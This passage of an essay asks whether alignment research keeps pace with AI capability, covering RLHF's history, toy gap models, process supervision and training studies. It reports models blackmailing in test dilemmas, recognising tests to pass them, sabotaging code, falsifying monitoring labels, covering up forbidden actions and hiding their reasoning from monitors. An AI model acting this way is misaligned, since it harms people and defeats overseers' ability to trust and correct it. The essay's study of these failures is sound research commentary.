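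His main remedy is more public funding, along with citizен panels to examine researchers' value judgements. Public funding could support work with no commercial use, such as following up on advice a year later. It would also make the sources of funding more varied. Among the conference papers, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, and the next largest philanthropic funder appears in only 10.

Public grants can distort research too. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers may describe ordinary capability work as safety research to attract funding. Funders could make this harder by asking applicants to report how closely their safety metric correlates with general capability, and to show an improvement on that metric without changing the base model.

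## Whether alignment work that improves products narrows the gap

A funder can require that a safety method work on a fixed base model, but a company can still use the method to sell a more capable product. Learning from human feedback began as alignment research, and the leading AI companies all adopted it. It made their models more helpful and brought more money into the industry. People who accept that it had both effects still disagree about whether it narrowed the gap between value learning and capability or only sped up both.

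### From alignment research to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who made the argument about measurable goals in *What failure looks like*, first wrote about training AI on human judgements in 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explains that he thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it to take highly rated actions. He expected problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a deceptive system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct. But most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical anyway, so they weren't interested in the deeper problems. He wanted to get the simple version working so that people would start fixing them.

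Christiano began working full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered using feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. In their paper that year, they trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between short video clips. A prototype with language models didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, wanted to start with human feedback and then move on to debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. He started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first human-feedback project with language models in 2019.

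When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe led the effort to apply it, which produced InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike succeeded him. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### How much of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback

A few weeks after ChatGPT's release, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this baffling because he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and so responsible for most of the success of the most popular AI product so far.

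Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3. He added that ChatGPT was built for conversation and was much easier for the public to try, and that few people had noticed how good language models already were. He thought OpenAI would have had about the same success if it had trained the model only on examples of good conversations. He cited comparisons of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two models that OpenAI sold to developers. Only the second was trained with RLHF, and the differences he had seen were real but modest.

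Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which became notorious for its aggressive replies in early 2023. Gwern, an outside commentator, guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next-best alternative to RLHF had produced an "economically unviable" product. Another commenter added that average scores on ordinary tasks show little about how a chatbot behaves when people try to make it misbehave.

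The Sydney comparison depends on a guess about how Microsoft trained it, and Sydney also searched the web, which gave users another way to manipulate it. Both men could still be right, because RLHF may have made little difference to ordinary answers but a big difference to the rare ones that embarrass a large company.

They then tried to estimate how much ChatGPT had accelerated AI. Habryka guessed that it had brought in about \$10 billion of extra investment, out of a total of \$200–500 billion in 2023. Christiano accepted that a rise of 2–5% was plausible on such a broad definition of AI investment. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI (AI with roughly human abilities in every area) by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks, partly because he thought this money went more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, and partly because he thought ChatGPT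 had started a race between Microsoft and Google. Another commenter thought Habryka's investment total was inflated and guessed that the major companies would spend about \$50 billion, which would make \$10 billion a fifth of the total.

These are rough guesses, and even the largest is less than four months. Whether the acceleration was worthwhile depends mostly on what alignment researchers got in return.

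### A method that helps both can widen the gap

A simple example makes the disagreement more exact. Put capability and alignment on the same scale by defining alignment as the highest level of capability at which known methods reliably get a model to do what people want. Suppose capability starts at 100 and rises by 20 points a year, while alignment starts at 80 and rises by 15. After $t$ years,

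$$\text{capability} = 100 + 20t \qquad\qquad \text{alignment} = 80 + 15t$$

The gap starts at 20 and grows by 5 a year. Now suppose somebody invents a method that adds $c$ points a year to capability and $a$ points a year to alignment:

$$\text{gap} = 20 + (5 + c - a)\,t$$

| Added each year to capability and alignment | Capability after four years | Alignment after four years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
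| Nothing | 180 | 140 | 40 |
| 4 and 2 | 196 | 148 | 48 |
| 2 and 4 | 188 | 156 | 32 |
| 2 and 8 | 188 | 172 | 16 |

The method that adds 4 to capability and 2 to alignment improves alignment, and companies will gladly adopt it, but it widens the gap. The method that adds 2 and 4 leaves the gap smaller than it would have been without it, but still larger than at the start. Only the last method lets alignment catch up. A negative alignment tax means only that $c$ is positive, so it doesn't show whether a method narrows the gap.

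Christiano's defence makes two claims about these numbers. One is that others would have developed RLHF fairly soon anyway. If the method adds 4 and 2 points, and rivals would have introduced it a year later, inventing it now widens the gap by 2 points in total rather than by 2 points every year. The same reasoning also shrinks the benefit. Habryka recalled that people used to defend work on RLHF by saying that it might not happen without them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was inevitable. Christiano said he had never held that earlier view.

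Habryka also pointed out that no other organisation focused on capability had set up RLHF before ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. A clean test of whether RLHF was inevitable would need a team with no connection to OpenAI's. Even a human-feedback team at DeepMind might not qualify, because Irving had moved there from OpenAI.

The other claim is that simple methods make better ones possible. Debate and similar proposals also require a model to learn from an expensive judge, so researchers needed to get that working first. Suppose the method that adds 4 points a year to capability and 2 to alignment leads, after two years, to a second method that adds 10 points a year to alignment alone. The gap after four years is then 28, instead of 40 with neither method. On this view, the early acceleration was justified.

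Christiano concedes that this part of his plan went badly for a while. He had expected debate and methods that break up tasks to start giving interesting results with fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. He could have worked on something else in the meantime, and he considers this the best argument that his work had little impact.

He also argues that holding back useful methods would have caused problems later, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been more abrupt when they found out. To him, trying to slow AI down by making it worse at doing what people want is like opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters turn against them. But he doesn't think every improvement to RLHF counts as alignment research. He wants researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure,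 such as a model giving wrong answers that its human judges can't detect.

### Less time for treaties

Critch argued in 2020 that progress in alignment lets companies deploy powerful AI systems sooner, "shortening society's headway for establishing international treaties" on how people may use them. He was concerned about what happens when many well-aligned systems serve many different owners, which the size of the gap doesn't measure.

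Suppose companies in the example hold back a powerful kind of agent until alignment reaches 140. That takes four years without a new method, and about two years and seven months with the method that adds 2 and 8. Governments therefore have 17 months less to prepare with the method that does most to close the gap.

Better alignment speeds up deployment when companies hold back models over alignment faults, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for being less honest and more likely to act without permission. A method that fixed those faults in September 2026 would probably have let OpenAI release the model in October. Better alignment would speed up deployment less where companies release models despite such faults, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o.

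Extra time also helps little if nobody uses it. One commenter on Christiano's defence thought that sudden, disruptive advances might increase public support for regulation, and that Microsoft and Google might welcome rules that burdened their smaller competitors. Habryka expected regulation to be much harder with both companies in the race.

Critch's own remedy is research that makes regulation easier. A company can say that a public demand is impossible to meet if the technique it requires is ten years of research away, but that excuse is much weaker once computer scientists have published the technique. He gives fairness and interpretability as examples. Customers may never ask for such techniques, so the market can't be relied on to fund this work.

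### What became of process supervision

In 2023, OpenAI presented process supervision, which rewards each correct step in a model's reasoning, as an alignment method with a "negative alignment tax", meaning that it improves performance instead of reducing it, at least in maths. A commenter objected that the experiments were all about capability. OpenAI had measured the capability gain but argued for the alignment benefit without measuring it. It also compared reward models only on how well they selected among finished solutions, and a good method for selecting solutions may not be the best one for training a model to write them.

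Checkable rewards then offered an easier way to train the same ability. A program can instantly compare a final answer with the right one, but rewarding each step of a solution requires a person or model to judge it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Save the Good Prefix* that most reinforcement learning for reasoning now rewards only outcomes, and that the scores from step-level reward models are often noisy and hard to evaluate. A judge that is right about 95% of steps, with independent errors, will assess every step of a 20-step solution correctly only 36% of the time.

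Researchers still use step-level judgements, but mainly to make models more accurate. Suppose a model fails all eight attempts at a hard problem. A checkable reward gives every attempt a zero, so it doesn't show which came closest. A judge that finds the first wrong step can distinguish an attempt that went wrong on the last line from one that was wrong from the start. Liu and colleagues use process supervision in this way, to preserve the good opening of a solution and penalise the specific error.

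Companies may use step-level feedback in ways they don't publish, so its commercial history is uncertain. But the research suggests that a negative alignment tax can disappear when somebody finds a cheaper way to get the same capability. Developers who had adopted process supervision only to improve accuracy then had little commercial reason to keep it, even though earlier research found that it made models less likely to reach right answers through wrong reasoning. RLHF lasted longer, probably because no program can check whether a conversation was helpful.

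### Training that reaches new situations

Companies train most heavily for the situations their customers face. For value learning to keep up with capability, that training has to affect behaviour in situations that neither customers nor testers have thought of. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him.

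*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem mainly to gaps in Claude's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which Claude had no tools. That had been enough for a chatbot, but Claude was becoming an agent that could read email and take actions. This is a small example of alignment falling behind, because the product gained new abilities while its training in values still focused on the old ones.

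The researchers then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each misbehaved, on average, across dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about its values | 30 million | 3% |
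| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, although they contained about a twenty-eighth as much text and looked much less like the test. In them, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and Claude helped the user think it through. The quality of Claude's answers mattered a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), misbehaviour rose to 19%.

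A separate automated audit covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the original test did not improve results on such audits, while the model trained on advice did best overall. A company that looked only at the original test would have thought the two methods equally good. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the dilemmas. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

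In another experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AI characters lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at harmlessness, so it was the kind most likely to preserve the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating, which was the danger in the o3 experiments.

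The low cost of this training is encouraging. Three million tokens is a tiny amount, so a company that knows what training text to write can afford it. Finding out what to write was the expensive part, and a company whose tests already looked good would have had little reason to try.

### When the tests stop working

A low rate of misbehaviour can also mean that a model has recognised the test. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell to 0%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model had become better at noticing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in the model's internal activity that appeared when the model suspected a test. When they subtracted this pattern, the rate rose to about 8%.

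The models in Kutasov and colleagues' main experiments finished pre-training before Anthropic published its blackmail scenario, so their pre-training data couldn't have described it. They might still have detected something artificial about the scenario.

AI systems can now do some of this research, which could speed up alignment and capability together. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train away ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents searched the literature, proposed methods and tested them in training runs of about half an hour. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

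Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks already measured them. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), it is "enormously challenging" to measure the success of alignment research, as opposed to common failures. Automation may therefore speed up capability research and the measurable part of alignment research but help much less with the rest of alignment research, as one would expect from Christiano's argument about measurable goals.

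In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that most language models at the time were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones. Later models have still gone wrong in unexpected ways. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists four case studies from 2026 in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers.

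### Interpretability turns to nearer goals

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain completely how neural networks work by breaking them down into parts people can understand. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Nanda and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly.

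This could be an example of incentives pulling research towards quick, measurable results. Critch had rated interpretability 8 out of 10 for helping to prevent human extinction, but said he might lose enthusiasm if it came to serve mainly commercial or military goals. However, Anthropic doesn't mention sales among its reasons. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Explaining a model completely had also proved difficult, so the team may have given up less than its original ambition suggests.

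Models' written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Process supervision was meant to produce reasoning that people could check, but it might not have prevented this, since a model rewarded for steps that look right could learn to write acceptable steps while solving the problem internally. Anthropic now runs monitors that translate internal activity into text, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

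Lindsey also reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that some training carried over to other contexts and some didn't. But it is a reason not to assume that the successful methods have solved the problem, especially since the warning comes from the same company seven months later.

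### Measuring the lag

Researchers could test whether alignment is catching up with capability by comparing two task lengths, both measured in skilled human working time. The first is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The second is the length of the longest tasks on which it acts against its user's wishes in fewer than 1% of runs. Three hundred runs without such an act would give about 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%.

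Suppose a model can complete 40-hour tasks but is trustworthy only up to 10 hours. A year later, its successor can complete 160-hour tasks:

| | Can complete | Trustworthy up to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40 hours | 10 hours | 12 months |
| Successor, if alignment catches up | 160 hours | 80 hours | 6 months |
| Successor, if alignment falls behind | 160 hours | 20 hours | 18 months |

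Capability doubles every six months in this table, so the first model's trustworthy range matches the capability of a year earlier. In the last row, alignment has doubled in a year and a company could truthfully advertise the improvement, but alignment's lag behind capability has grown by six months.

A developer could judge a method by training the same base model with and without it and comparing how much each length increased. A method that doubled the first length but left the second unchanged would sell well and widen the gap. The auditors would need to write new scenarios after training and check whether behaviour changed when they suppressed the model's suspicion that it was being tested. They would also need to test advice whose results appear only months later, because an agent can handle files without error and still tell people what they want to hear.
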